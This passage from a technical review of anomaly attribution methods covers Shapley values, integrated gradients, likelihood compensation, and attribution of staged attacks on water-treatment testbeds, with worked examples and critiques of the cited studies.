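| 5 | (2, 1) | (−14, −7) | (−8, −4) |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (8, 4) |

Shapley values with the same baseline equal the IG values in both columns. All three methods now respond to the measurement. (For a reading of 1, the two IG columns agree by coincidence.)

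The attributions of −14 and −7 are negative because the baseline is more abnormal than the observation. When the meter shows 5, the squared error is 4 at the observation but 25 at the baseline, where the model predicts 0. Moving from the baseline to the observation therefore lowers the score by 21. IG correctly attributes this decrease to both inputs, but that doesn't explain why there was an alarm.

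An ordinary input can thus be a bad baseline. The baseline has to be normal in combination with the measurement, so for a reading of 5, it should be an input where the model predicts about 5. One such input is (1.8, 1.4). With this baseline, IG attributes 3.2 to $a$ and 0.8 to $b$, which add up to the alarm's full score of 4.

The theorems are therefore narrower than *Computing Input Responsibility Scores in Black-Box Anomaly Detection* (Ide, 2024) suggests by calling them "strong impossibility results". They rule out attributing the signed deviation, but an engineer can still attribute the anomaly score, as Google does with its classifier. They also make Idé and Abe's experiments hard to interpret, because the experiments apply the established methods to $f(x) - y$, while the new method uses the squared deviation.

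### Shapley values and expected IG

The same paper's theorem that Shapley values and expected IG agree up to second order comes from comparing their Taylor expansions. For both methods, the attribution of input $i$ begins with

$$\langle x_i - x_i' \rangle \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \langle (x_i - x_i')(x_k - x_k') \rangle \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_k}$$

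The angle brackets denote averages over baselines $x'$ drawn from the data, and the derivatives are evaluated at the observation. For two different inputs, the factor of one half in IG comes from averaging the gradient along the straight line. In the Shapley value, it arises because the term for inputs $i$ and $k$ counts only if $i$ is added before $k$, which happens in half of the orders.

IG and Shapley values can differ when a function has terms of third order or higher. For $f = a^2 b$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, IG gives two thirds to $a$ and one third to $b$, while the Shapley values are one half each.

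The theorem holds only for independent replacement, which draws the missing features from the data without regard to the known ones. Idé and Abe say that they use the conditional-expectation version of the Shapley value, but their formulas use independent replacement. In the water tank example, the score is exactly quadratic, so the theorem predicts that independent replacement and expected IG agree exactly. Both give (46.4, −1.0), whereas true conditional averaging gives (27.2, 18.2).

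### Correcting the inputs instead of dividing the score

*Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* proposed likelihood compensation, which calculates how the inputs would have to differ for the model to predict the metered energy use. On a plot of energy use against temperature, this is the horizontal distance between the observation and the model's curve, while the deviation is the vertical distance. Like the minimising rule for Shapley values, the method searches for a nearby point with a low anomaly score, but it reports how far each input had to move.

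The method searches for the correction $\delta$, with one entry per input, that minimises

$$\frac{(y - f(x + \delta))^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^2 + \nu \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The first term is the anomaly score after the correction. The variance $\sigma^2$ comes from the model's errors on other observations, with more weight on those with similar inputs.

The other two terms are penalties that keep the correction small. The penalty on absolute values, with strength $\nu$, sets minor corrections to exactly zero, so the user sees a short list of inputs. On its own, it tends to pick one of several correlated inputs at random. The penalty on squares, with strength $\lambda$, counteracts this and controls the overall size of the correction.

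The search starts close to $\delta = 0$ and repeats two steps. The first moves the correction in the direction that brings the prediction closer to the measurement:

$$\phi = (1 - \kappa\lambda)\,\delta + \kappa\, \frac{y - f(x + \delta)}{\sigma^2}\, \nabla f(x + \delta)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the step size, which starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 2% per round. The second step produces the new $\delta$ by moving every entry of $\phi$ towards zero by $\kappa\nu$ and setting any entry smaller than $\kappa\nu$ in magnitude to zero. Since the user cannot compute the gradient $\nabla f$ directly, the software nudges each input by small random amounts, queries the model and averages the slopes. Ten nudges per input were enough in the experiments.

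In the example with a meter reading of 5, the prediction is 2 too low. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, a constant step size of 0.1 and no penalties, the first round gives a correction of (0.4, 0.2) and raises the prediction from 3 to 4. The second round brings the correction to (0.6, 0.3) and the prediction to 4.5. The corrections approach (0.8, 0.4), the smallest change that makes the model predict exactly 5. For a reading of 1, the result is (−0.8, −0.4). The managers can see from the signs that the inputs were too low for a reading of 5 and too high for a reading of 1.

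With the penalties, the corrected prediction no longer matches the reading exactly. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\nu = 0.1$, the correction for a reading of 5 is (0.75, 0.27), and the corrected prediction is 4.76. Raising $\nu$ to 0.5 changes the correction to (0.78, 0), which removes $b$ from the explanation. In practice, users choose $\nu$ by hand, so the number of inputs in the explanation depends partly on their choice.

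Which correction is smallest also depends on how the software compares changes in different inputs. Idé and Abe recommend rescaling each input to a variance of 1, so that a change of one standard deviation in temperature counts as much as one in humidity. The penalties don't ensure that the corrected inputs could occur together, but users could add a term for that, according to the 2021 conference paper.

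For a linear model without penalties, the correction is the gradient multiplied by a single number that depends on the deviation. The measurement determines the sign and size of the correction, but the ranking of the inputs is the same as LIME's. Likelihood compensation can rank the inputs differently only when the model curves between the observation and the corrected input, or when the penalties change the order.

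### A sinusoid and three public datasets

Idé and Abe first tested the method on $f = 2\cos(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$ at the point (0.5, 0), where the prediction is 0. (One of their two papers prints a sine in the second factor, but that would make the function flat along the line they plot.) The values below come from *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (Idé and Abe, 2023), except those in the last row, which follow from the gradient formula.

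| Method | $y = 1$ | $y = 0$ | $y = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood compensation | (−0.17, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.17, 0) |
| LIME on $f - y$ | (−6.3, 0) | (−6.3, 0) | (−6.3, 0) |
| IG of $f - y$, baseline (0, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| IG of $f - y$, baseline (0, 1) | (−0.7, 2.7) | (−0.7, 2.7) | (−0.7, 2.7) |
| Shapley values of $f - y$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| LIME on $(f - y)^2$ | (12.6, 0) | (0, 0) | (−12.6, 0) |

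In the paper's comparison, only likelihood compensation and its probabilistic successor, which gives the same values here, produce zero attributions when the prediction is right and attributions of opposite sign when it is wrong in opposite directions. But LIME can do both when applied to the squared deviation. Its signs are reversed because its slopes show which change would raise the score, whereas likelihood compensation computes a correction that would lower it.

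The public datasets cover house prices in Boston and California and the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. For each dataset, Idé and Abe trained a model, selected the five observations with the highest anomaly scores, and measured how well the other methods agreed with likelihood compensation. The table gives the percentage of the top quarter of inputs that each method shared with likelihood compensation. The Z-score is an input's distance from its mean in standard deviations.

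| | LIME | IG | Shapley values | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 80 | 80 | 67 | 27 |
| California | 100 | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Diabetes | 90 | 80 | 80 | 20 |

Methods that ignore the measurement therefore mostly picked out the same inputs, as expected if the models were roughly linear near these observations. LIME agreed less well on signs, which matched for 48% to 85% of inputs. These results do not show which method is right, because the datasets do not record what made each observation unusual.

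The sign of a feature's score shows whether its value was too high or too low. One Boston district had somewhat too many rooms per home for its low price. In a California district, households were unusually large, but every method except the Z-score gave this almost no weight, since household size hardly affects the predicted price. Likelihood compensation attributed the anomaly to the district's median income, which was too low for its house prices.

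Shapley values and expected IG were also unstable when little data was available. For one Boston district, Idé and Abe recomputed them ten times, each time with a random sample of 100 training records. The standard deviation of the attribution for the number of rooms exceeded the attribution's size. Likelihood compensation avoids this problem because it draws no baselines from the data.

### A range for each correction

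The probabilistic successor, generative perturbation analysis, also estimates how certain each correction is. It treats each correction as probably close to zero and calculates which values are plausible given the measurement. It also allows for uncertainty about the noise, which makes it more tolerant of large deviations. The software first finds the most probable corrections for all inputs together. It then varies the correction for one input at a time, keeping the others at their most probable values, and plots how plausible each value is.

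A narrow peak means only a small range of corrections fits the measurement, and a flat curve means the input has little effect on the prediction. For three unusual California districts analysed together, the curve for latitude had a sharp peak below zero, so their high house prices would have been more typical further south. A Bayesian version of LIME gave every input a curve of the same width, because its estimate of uncertainty doesn't depend on the model it explains.

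Fixing the other inputs can make the curves too narrow. In the example with a meter reading of 5, corrections of (1, 0) and (0, 2) explain the reading as well as (0.8, 0.4) does. But once $b$'s correction is fixed at 0.4, only values near 0.8 work for $a$, so the curve makes $a$'s correction look more certain than it is.

In the diabetes data, the method gave one patient's body-mass index a correction of −0.81 in rescaled units. The patient's disease had progressed less than the model expected for someone of that weight. Idé and Abe describe such results as actionable. Lowering the index would make the record look more typical, but that doesn't mean losing weight would benefit the patient.

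### Two public holidays

The building is an office in India, and the data cover October 2017. Each hour has 12 inputs: the time of day, four weather measurements and one indicator for each day of the week. Before the analysis, the researchers interviewed ten professionals about what they wanted from an explanation. They most wanted to know how uncertain forecasts were and to diagnose past anomalies.

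The anomaly score peaked on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. The researchers computed one correction per day, applied it to all 24 hourly readings, and set the penalties to give the level of detail the professionals preferred. Around Thursday 19 October, the largest corrections were to the time of day and the Saturday and Sunday indicators, showing that the building had used electricity as it would on a weekend.

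The 19th was a national holiday, as was 2 October. *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* concludes that the equipment was most likely fine and that the model lacked a full calendar. LIME showed much the same weekly pattern all month, and the Z-scores mainly followed the weather.

All 12 inputs were correct on the 19th, which really was a Thursday. The root cause was not among them, so the method attributed the alarm to the most closely related inputs. The corrected input is a mixture of Thursday, Saturday and Sunday, which doesn't describe a real day, but it was still a good clue for someone who knew the local holidays.

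The researchers report that the professionals highly appreciated the finding, and Idé and Abe add that IBM later included the method in a product. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one building and one month, and anyone could have spotted the holidays by checking a calendar. The papers do not report how often the explanations were right or whether the professionals would have taken longer to find the cause without them.

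Idé and Abe left IG out of this comparison because it needs a baseline. A Sunday from the same month with similar electricity use would have worked, because the holiday's meter readings would be normal for that day. An ordinary Thursday, the obvious choice, would have failed. Its inputs are nearly the same as the holiday's, so the model predicts almost the same high consumption and the score barely changes between the two. Likelihood compensation finds a comparison like the Sunday without anyone having to choose it.

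### A faulty meter

Likelihood compensation adjusts only the inputs, so it implicitly assumes the meter is accurate. Idé and Abe reply that their model already allows for measurement noise through $\sigma^2$. They argue that if the error goes far beyond that, the attribution problem is ill-posed for any method.

One deviation isn't enough to tell which number is wrong, but the method's correction doesn't reflect this ambiguity. If the building used 3 units and a broken meter showed 5, the correction would still be (0.8, 0.4), the same as if both inputs had been too low, and a manager would check two sensors that work.

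A simple extension would let the search correct the meter reading as well. If a one-unit error in the meter counts the same as a one-unit error in an input, the smallest combined correction raises $a$ by 0.67 and b by 0.33 and lowers the meter reading by 0.33. This doesn't identify the faulty device, and the shares depend on how much the manager trusts each one, but it does include the meter as a possible source of the error.

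Sometimes no correction to the inputs can close the gap between the prediction and the measurement. The sinusoid never exceeds 2, so for a measurement of 3 the search moves $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0 and stops with a gap of 1. A building's meter may likewise show more electricity use than the model predicts for any weather or time of day. If the software reported the remaining gap next to the corrections, the manager would have a reason to check the meter or the model before the sensors.

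## Attacks on water-treatment plants

Engineers at two water testbeds in Singapore know which devices were attacked because they staged the attacks themselves, whereas nobody could be certain which number was wrong in the office building. The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) is a scaled-down treatment plant with six stages and 51 sensors and actuators (devices, such as pumps and valves, that act on the water). WADI is a water distribution network. The engineers recorded each testbed running normally, then staged attacks in which they forged a sensor's readings or took control of an actuator. They logged each attack's start, end and target.

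This makes an attribution easy to score by checking whether it ranks the manipulated component highly. However, this score measures whether the attribution finds the root cause, and a faithful attribution may well name a pump that ran too long because of a forged water-level reading.

### 156 manipulations and a public set of 286

Early tests on such data were small. Kravchik and Shabtai reported that the features with the largest prediction errors correctly located eight of ten SWaT attacks, and Hwang and Lee tested only two attacks on another system. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (ICS stands for industrial control system), Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) used 32 attacks from SWaT and 15 from WADI. Some attacks altered several features, so the 47 attacks contain 67 manipulations, which they scored separately.

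Fung and colleagues added synthetic anomalies from a simulator of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant. They held one feature at a time at a false value 2, 3 or 5 standard deviations above its mean, or 2 below. They planned 100 runs, but 11 shut the simulated plant down, leaving 89. The main results use these 89 and the 67 real manipulations, 156 in total.

The paper also announces a public set of 286 synthetic anomalies. The set includes two stealthier versions of the manipulations, which the paper uses only in a small side experiment. The paper does not break the number down, but three versions of 100 planned runs would make 300, and the shutdowns would reduce that to about 286.

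### Explaining an error in a forecast

Two of the five detectors are statistical and treat each feature separately. AR predicts a feature's next value from its last ten, and PASAD measures how far a signal has departed from its usual patterns. The other three are neural networks of different designs, called CNN, GRU and LSTM. Each network receives the last 50 readings of every feature and predicts the next reading of all $n$ features. The anomaly score is the average squared error:

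$$s_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_{t,j} - \hat{x}_{t,j})^2$$

The simplest attribution ranks features by their raw errors, which are their terms in this sum. Fung and colleagues compared raw errors with eight attribution methods. Four use the network's gradients: saliency maps, which here multiply the gradient of the score by the input; SmoothGrad, which averages saliency maps over noisy copies of the input; IG; and expected gradients. The other four, which only query the network, are LIME, SHAP, LEMNA (a relative of LIME designed for security software) and a counterfactual method that replaces a feature's readings with average ones and records the change in score.

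All eight methods divide blame among the readings in the 50-step window. The current state $x_t$, against which the detector checks the prediction, is not among them. The gradient for a reading of feature $i$ from $k$ steps ago shows the consequence:

$$\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_{t-k,i}} = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (x_{t,j} - \hat{x}_{t,j})\,\frac{\partial \hat{x}_{t,j}}{\partial x_{t-k,i}}$$

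An old reading matters only through its influence on the predictions. If a forged value has just appeared in $x_t$, raw errors can reveal it, but the gradient methods cannot attribute the alarm to it because it is not yet an input.

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA expect a model with a single output, so Fung and colleagues apply them to the feature with the largest prediction error. If these methods explain the predicted value, as this set-up implies, Idé and Abe's objection applies again. In that case, the size of the error determines which prediction is explained but does not affect the attribution.

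IG uses each feature's average value in normal operation as the baseline and takes 200 steps along the path. The plant may never be in this average state. For example, a valve that is open half of the time has an average position of half open. A window of constant averages also contains none of the plant's normal movement. Expected gradients use real windows from normal operation, but sample them without distinguishing between operating modes.

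To compare plants of different sizes, the study ranks the features by attribution and divides the manipulated feature's rank by the number of features. AvgRank is the average of this value over all manipulations. Lower is better, and a random order gives about 0.5.

### Where the manipulated feature ranked

The table gives the results for raw errors at the moment each detector first raised an alarm. (For PASAD and the GRU, the paper's text gives lower counts of detected manipulations than its tables do, and the counts here are from the tables.)

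| Detector | Manipulations detected | Ranked first | In top five | In top ten | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 128 | 8% | 23% | 35% | 0.383 |
| PASAD | 130 | 18% | 33% | 47% | 0.304 |
| CNN | 103 | 39% | 57% | 68% | 0.187 |
| GRU | 86 | 30% | 63% | 72% | 0.141 |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 55% | 66% | 0.171 |

The statistical detectors caught the most manipulations but were the worst at locating them. They model each feature separately, so they cannot identify when a feature is only reacting to another. The networks located manipulations better, but their averages correspond to ranking the manipulated feature roughly seventh to tenth in a plant with 51 features, well short of the eight successes in ten reported earlier.

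The GRU may lead the other networks because it detected fewer and easier manipulations. In the study's rankings for all 156 manipulations, detected or not, using windows that started when the manipulation did, the averages work out to 0.22 for the CNN, 0.23 for the LSTM and 0.24 for the GRU.

At the moment of the alarm, raw errors beat three more elaborate attribution methods on all three networks. AvgRank across the networks was 0.22 to 0.26 for saliency maps, 0.19 to 0.22 for SHAP and 0.24 to 0.25 for LEMNA.

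Fung and colleagues dropped IG, expected gradients and LIME before this test, after a screening experiment. They took a normal window, treated the network's own prediction from it as the true next state, and then shifted one feature in the window by two standard deviations. This made the shifted feature the only source of error, and each method had to find it. The paper mostly shows the results as bars without printed values. Saliency maps beat IG and expected gradients for every network and plant. For the CNN on SWaT, the shifted feature's average rank was 2.6 with saliency maps and with SHAP, 3.8 with LEMNA and 16.4 with raw errors.

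IG did poorly in this experiment because of its baseline. If the baseline had been the unshifted window, only one feature would have differed from it, so IG would have given that feature the entire score and ranked it first whenever the shift affected the prediction. In a real attack nobody has the unshifted window, but a similar normal window, like the nearest normal reading in Google's system, would be closer to it than the plant's average is. The experiment also put raw errors at a disadvantage, because the shifted feature's own next value stayed normal.

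### Alarms that come too early or too late

Suppose a manipulation begins at step 0. If the alarm comes at step 10, the window holds 40 normal readings of the manipulated feature and only 10 false ones. By step 50, all its readings in the window are false. Meanwhile, controllers respond to the false value and tanks fill or empty, so the readings of other features in the window change too. This differs from smearing, where healthy features receive blame for readings that have not changed.

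One SWaT attack set a chemical analyser, AIT504, to a false value of 16, which caused the plant to shut down a filtration sequence. The GRU's error on the analyser alone was too small to trigger an alarm. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, when errors on the features that reacted had pushed the total error over the threshold, and by then many features looked abnormal.

The table shows how the CNN's AvgRank depends on the delay between the start of the manipulation and the alarm. The last row uses the same manipulations as the row above it, but its window starts exactly when the manipulation does.

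| Time of the alarm | Raw errors | Saliency map | SHAP | LEMNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–49 (52 manipulations) | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.279 | 0.388 |
| Steps 50–99 (10) | 0.228 | 0.145 | 0.113 | 0.122 |
| Step 100 or later (41) | 0.095 | 0.225 | 0.182 | 0.096 |
| All 103, window ending at the alarm | 0.187 | 0.257 | 0.224 | 0.246 |
| All 103, window starting with the manipulation | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 0.112 |

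For the other networks, the well-timed window improved LEMNA from 0.242 to 0.083 (GRU) and from 0.236 to 0.107 (LSTM). Fung and colleagues conclude that attribution methods outperform raw errors when the window coincides with the start of the anomaly. Their results support this clearly only for LEMNA, since saliency maps and SHAP stayed within 0.015 of raw errors on every network and were sometimes worse.

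The delay also harms the methods unequally. Saliency maps and SHAP rank the manipulated feature worse when the alarm is late, as one would expect if side effects mislead them. LEMNA ranks it about as well after 100 steps as between 50 and 99, and is weakest when the alarm is early. A simple remedy for an early alarm is to wait about 50 steps, until false readings fill the window. This does not require knowing when the attack began, whereas the study used the attack log to choose its well-timed window.

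### Small changes and categorical actuators

The real manipulations range from 0.06 to 91 standard deviations from the feature's mean. Larger manipulations were easier to attribute with every method, and the correlations between the logarithm of the size and the rank ranged from −0.21 to −0.61. A small manipulation leaves the reading inside its normal range, so its effect on the prediction error is hard to distinguish from noise.

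The kind of component mattered too. These are the average ranks for the CNN, with windows that start with the manipulation:

| | Sensor | Continuous actuator | Categorical actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw errors | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.330 |
| Saliency map | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.281 |
| SHAP | 0.176 | 0.059 | 0.275 |
| LEMNA | 0.085 | 0.034 | 0.291 |

A continuous actuator can take any value in a range, while a categorical one has a few fixed states, such as on and off. When an attacker opens a valve, the flow meter behind it may have the largest prediction error, so ranking features by raw error would select the meter instead of the valve. Attribution methods can trace that error back to the valve's position in the input window, which is probably why they do so well on continuous actuators.

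This advantage mostly disappears with categorical actuators. A gradient describes the effect of opening a valve slightly, but the training data only show the valve fully open or fully closed, so training doesn't determine the network's response to positions in between. Methods that add small random changes to the inputs have the same problem.

Size and type are also connected. If a valve is normally open half the time, the open position is only one standard deviation from the mean. Forcing a valve open counts as a manipulation of two or more standard deviations only if the valve is normally open at most a fifth of the time. An attack on a valve can therefore affect the plant drastically and still count as a small manipulation. Fung and colleagues test each property separately, so their results do not show how much of the difficulty with categorical actuators comes from size.

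The same caution applies to the comparison of attacks on one feature with attacks on several. LEMNA's AvgRank was about 0.07 for single-feature attacks and 0.25 for multi-feature attacks. But the multi-feature attacks all come from the real plants, while the single-feature attacks include all 89 from the simulator.

Stealthier manipulations reduced accuracy further. In the side experiment, the false value either rose gradually or kept the sensor's natural noise with a constant added. When the value rose gradually, the CNN took an average of 1,232 seconds to raise its alarm instead of 200, and LEMNA's AvgRank went from 0.117 to 0.551, no better than a random order. The AvgRank of raw errors rose only from 0.075 to 0.147. These averages cover only the five cases that every network detected in every version, but they suggest that LEMNA's lead depends on abrupt attacks.

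### Averaging several attributions

Since raw errors work better for sensors and attribution methods for continuous actuators, Fung and colleagues combined them. They normalise the raw error $E_j$, the saliency map $S_j$ and the LEMNA attribution $L_j$ of each feature and add them up, with an extra weight $w$ for actuators:

$$A_j = \begin{cases} E_j + S_j + L_j & \text{if } j \text{ is a sensor} \\ E_j + w\,(S_j + L_j) & \text{if } j \text{ is an actuator} \end{cases}$$

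The ensemble had a lower AvgRank than any of its parts at most time steps, both after the start of the manipulation and after the alarm. For the CNN, the best weight was between 1.5 and 3.25 on all three plants. The paper recommends using a weight of 2.5 and computing the attributions 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm, so that more false readings enter the window.

The paper plots these results as curves and gives numerical ranks for the ensemble for only one SWaT attack, which it uses to demonstrate the software. Over the period after the alarm, the ensemble ranked the manipulated valve 2.8 on average, compared with 14.0 for raw errors and 13.8 for LEMNA. The saliency map alone did better, at 1.3. Averaging the methods keeps an operator from relying on the worst one for a given attack, but sometimes gives a worse result than the best one. The study also chose the weight using the same manipulations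 it used to evaluate the ensemble, so the gain on a new plant could be smaller.

### Seven operators and a list of suspects

Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with control systems, from electricity transmission to unmanned vehicles, to find out whether imperfect attributions would be useful. Each saw a sample list of suspected components for a SWaT attack, in a version of the plant with 34 features. They rated the usefulness of lists of different lengths on a scale from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). The percentages are the survey's hypothetical error rates, or how often the manipulated component would be missing from the list.

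| Features shown | High error rate | Medium error rate | Low error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |
| All 34 | – | – | 2.43 (0%) |

The medium rates roughly match the ensemble's performance on SWaT, and the high rates match that of raw errors. This suggests that the operators would find the ensemble moderately useful if it listed 20 suspects, and raw errors slightly useful at best. Some had complained that false alarms already send them on "wild goose chases", and two said that operators would be unlikely to trust a tool with a high error rate.

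Fung and colleagues infer a preference for lists of 10 to 20 features. The ratings also suggest that length is a drawback, because a list of five with a 10% error rate scored 4.14 and a list of 20 with the same rate scored 3.14. However, each question presented three error rates together, so respondents may have given the 10% rate a higher score when it was the lowest of the three than when it was in the middle. With seven respondents and no real alarms, the survey is best treated as preliminary evidence.

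The paper's main advice is to use attributions after an incident rather than in real time. Plants usually archive past readings in a data historian, so an engineer investigating an incident can move the window back and forth until it captures the start. The attribution may then work even for attacks that the detector missed. With well-timed windows on the CNN, LEMNA's AvgRank was 0.106 for missed manipulations and 0.112 for detected ones, while that of raw errors rose from 0.164 to 0.334. But if no alarm has sounded, the engineer needs another clue, such as an overflowing tank, to know which hour of the archive to check.

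### Later tests on the same plants

Avdalović, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution*, followed the same set-up with an LSTM and averaged the attributions over the 50 steps after each alarm. Their factorization machine (FM) is fitted to slightly altered copies of the window, like LIME, but has a term for each pair of features:

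$$\hat{y} = b + \sum_{i} w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle v_i, v_j \rangle\, x_i x_j$$

Each feature $i$ has a short vector $v_i$, and the product of two vectors measures how strongly the two features act together. The method scores each feature by adding its pair terms to its own weight. The table shows AvgRank.

| | SWaT, all attacks | SWaT, several features attacked | WADI, one feature attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
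| FM, equal weights | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| LEMNA | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| LIME | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Avdalović and colleagues emphasise the new method's gain of about 20% over SHAP and LEMNA when attackers altered several features, but that result comes from eight detected attacks, and over all SWaT attacks the method did worse than both. Results differed more between the plants than between most methods. SHAP ranked the manipulated feature first 71% of the time in the WADI test and 6% of the time on SWaT, so a result from one plant is a poor guide to results at another.

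Another approach attributes the alarm to a whole stage of the plant. *ShaTS* (2025) adapts Shapley values to time series and can treat the components of a stage as one player. In one SWaT attack on a first-stage valve, the component with the highest attribution was the tank's level sensor, at 31%, but the correct stage received 60%. In an attack on a fifth-stage valve, the top component was again wrong, but the correct stage received the highest stage attribution, 32%. Ordinary SHAP attributed that alarm mostly to the first stage. Stage-level attribution is less precise, but it still shows a technician which part of the plant to visit.

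Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, use a baseline that suits the moment of the alarm. For each sensor $j$, their software finds the $K = 3$ normal windows in which the other sensors behaved most similarly. It then replaces sensor $j$'s readings with those from each of these windows and averages the fall in the score:

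$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\,s(W) - s(W_{-j},\, W^{(k)}_j)\,\big]$$

Here $W$ is the window that triggered the alarm, $W_{-j}$ is that window without sensor $j$, and $W^{(k)}_j$ contains the replacement readings. The software compresses each window to eight or ten numbers before measuring similarity, because distances between windows of 50 readings from 51 features are unreliable.

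For the water tank, this rule with many neighbours would give about 46.4 to sensor 1 and 37.4 to sensor 2. These values are close to Alcala and Qin's contributions, and neither set has to add up to the score.

On SWaT, the better version put 54% of the manipulated components in its top three, against 39% for the *ShaTS* method and 5.5% for kernel SHAP. It also beat the *ShaTS* method with each of five detectors. This supports comparing an alarm with similar normal operation, but kernel SHAP is a weak baseline here. Picking three of the 51 components at random would find 5.9% of the manipulated ones on average, so Mishra and colleagues may have run kernel SHAP with unsuitable settings or background data. Their figures are averages over all abnormal windows, not just the one behind the first alarm, so they are not comparable with AvgRank at detection. The rule is also weaker when effects spread,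 because it uses the other sensors to find similar windows, and some of those sensors are by then abnormal themselves.

### An energy model of the plant

A paper from July 2026 leaves the detector out altogether. Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026), in *From Graphs to Gradients*, borrow a model from statistical physics in which every state of the plant has an energy $\mathcal{E}(x)$, and states with low energy are common:

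$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{-\beta\,\mathcal{E}(x)}, \qquad \mathcal{E}(x) = \sum_i \phi_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} \phi_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply they fall as the energy rises. The terms $\phi_i$ describe single components, and $\phi_{ij}$ describe pairs that the plant's layout and control logic connect. The energy is the negative log-likelihood from the start of this reference, apart from a constant and a scale factor.

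The method scores a component mainly by how steeply the energy changes with its value, $|\partial \mathcal{E}/\partial x_i|$. For a pump or valve with two states, it instead uses the difference in energy between on and off, because an ordinary gradient treats a valve as if it could be half open. There are two further scores. One measures how a component's value affects the probability of the plant's states overall, and the other measures how the energy curves around the highest-ranked components.

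An energy with quadratic terms can equal half the squared Mahalanobis distance. The attributions for the tank's reading of (3, 0) are then 15.8 and 14.2, which are too close to give much reason to suspect one thermometer over the other.

Evangelatos and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The links in their graph have no direction, and they state that it should not be read as a causal graph, because data showing that two components vary together do not determine which one drives the other. The direction has to come from knowledge of the control logic and the order of events. They nevertheless call the method causal attribution in places and write that it "approaches perfect identification of root causes" on SWaT. The discussion of faults that spread through a system covers methods that do use directed graphs.

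The evidence for near-perfect identification is thin. The paper compares its method only with GNNExplainer, which explains graph neural networks and whose first choice was almost never right. It does not test raw errors, SHAP or LEMNA. In its charts, the first choice becomes more accurate as more components are included, while a broader measure of the ranking gets worse. The paper does not explain how it chose the components. The new method also scores higher on stability when noise is added to the inputs, but stability is calculated as 1 minus the average change in the attributions, so dividing every attribution by ten would raise the score.

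Another difficulty is that the energy model has no terms for changes over time. In the paper's worked scenario, an attacker freezes a tank's level sensor at a low value, so the controller keeps the inflow pump running and the outlet valve closed until the tank overflows. At any single moment, the low level, running pump and closed valve are consistent with a tank filling normally. The contradiction appears only over time, because the reported level stays flat while water flows in.

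## Image and sound detectors that respond to the wrong evidence

A detector can correctly raise an alarm on a defective product while responding to something other than the defect. Such a detector does well in tests but may fail once the irrelevant cue changes. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face.

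Researchers used known attacks at the water plants to judge the attributions. A known defect can also help an engineer judge the detector. If a faithful attribution highlights the background of a photograph instead of the defect, the detector may have raised the alarm for a bad reason.

### Passing the score back through the detector

Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, developed an attribution method for one-class support vector machines. These detectors keep some of their normal training examples, called support vectors, and give a low anomaly score to inputs close to any of them. The method first rewrites the trained detector as a neural network with two layers:

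$$h_j = \frac{\lVert x - u_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} - \log \alpha_j, \qquad s(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{-h_j}$$

Here $u_j$ is a support vector, $\alpha_j$ is its weight, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The first layer measures the distance to each support vector. The second layer takes a soft minimum, which depends mostly on the smallest distances. The network is the same detector on a logarithmic scale, so it needs no retraining.

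Deep Taylor decomposition then passes the score back one layer at a time, using a Taylor expansion of each layer. The first step divides the score among the support vectors, with the largest shares going to the nearest ones:

$$R_j = \frac{e^{-h_j}}{\sum_k e^{-h_k}}\, s(x)$$

The second step divides each share among the features in proportion to their squared differences from that support vector:

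$$A_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i - u_{j,i})^2}{\lVert x - u_j \rVert^2}\, R_j$$

If the score exceeds what the distance to a support vector accounts for, the method leaves the excess unassigned.

Suppose the thermostat's detector has two support vectors of equal weight, a working morning with the reading and setpoint both at 21 °C and a night with both at 17 °C, and $\sigma$ is 2 °C. A reading of 17 °C with a setpoint of 21 °C then scores 2. This input is equally far from both support vectors, so each receives 1 point. The morning's point goes to the reading, since only the reading differs from the morning, and the night's point goes to the setpoint, since only the setpoint differs from the night.

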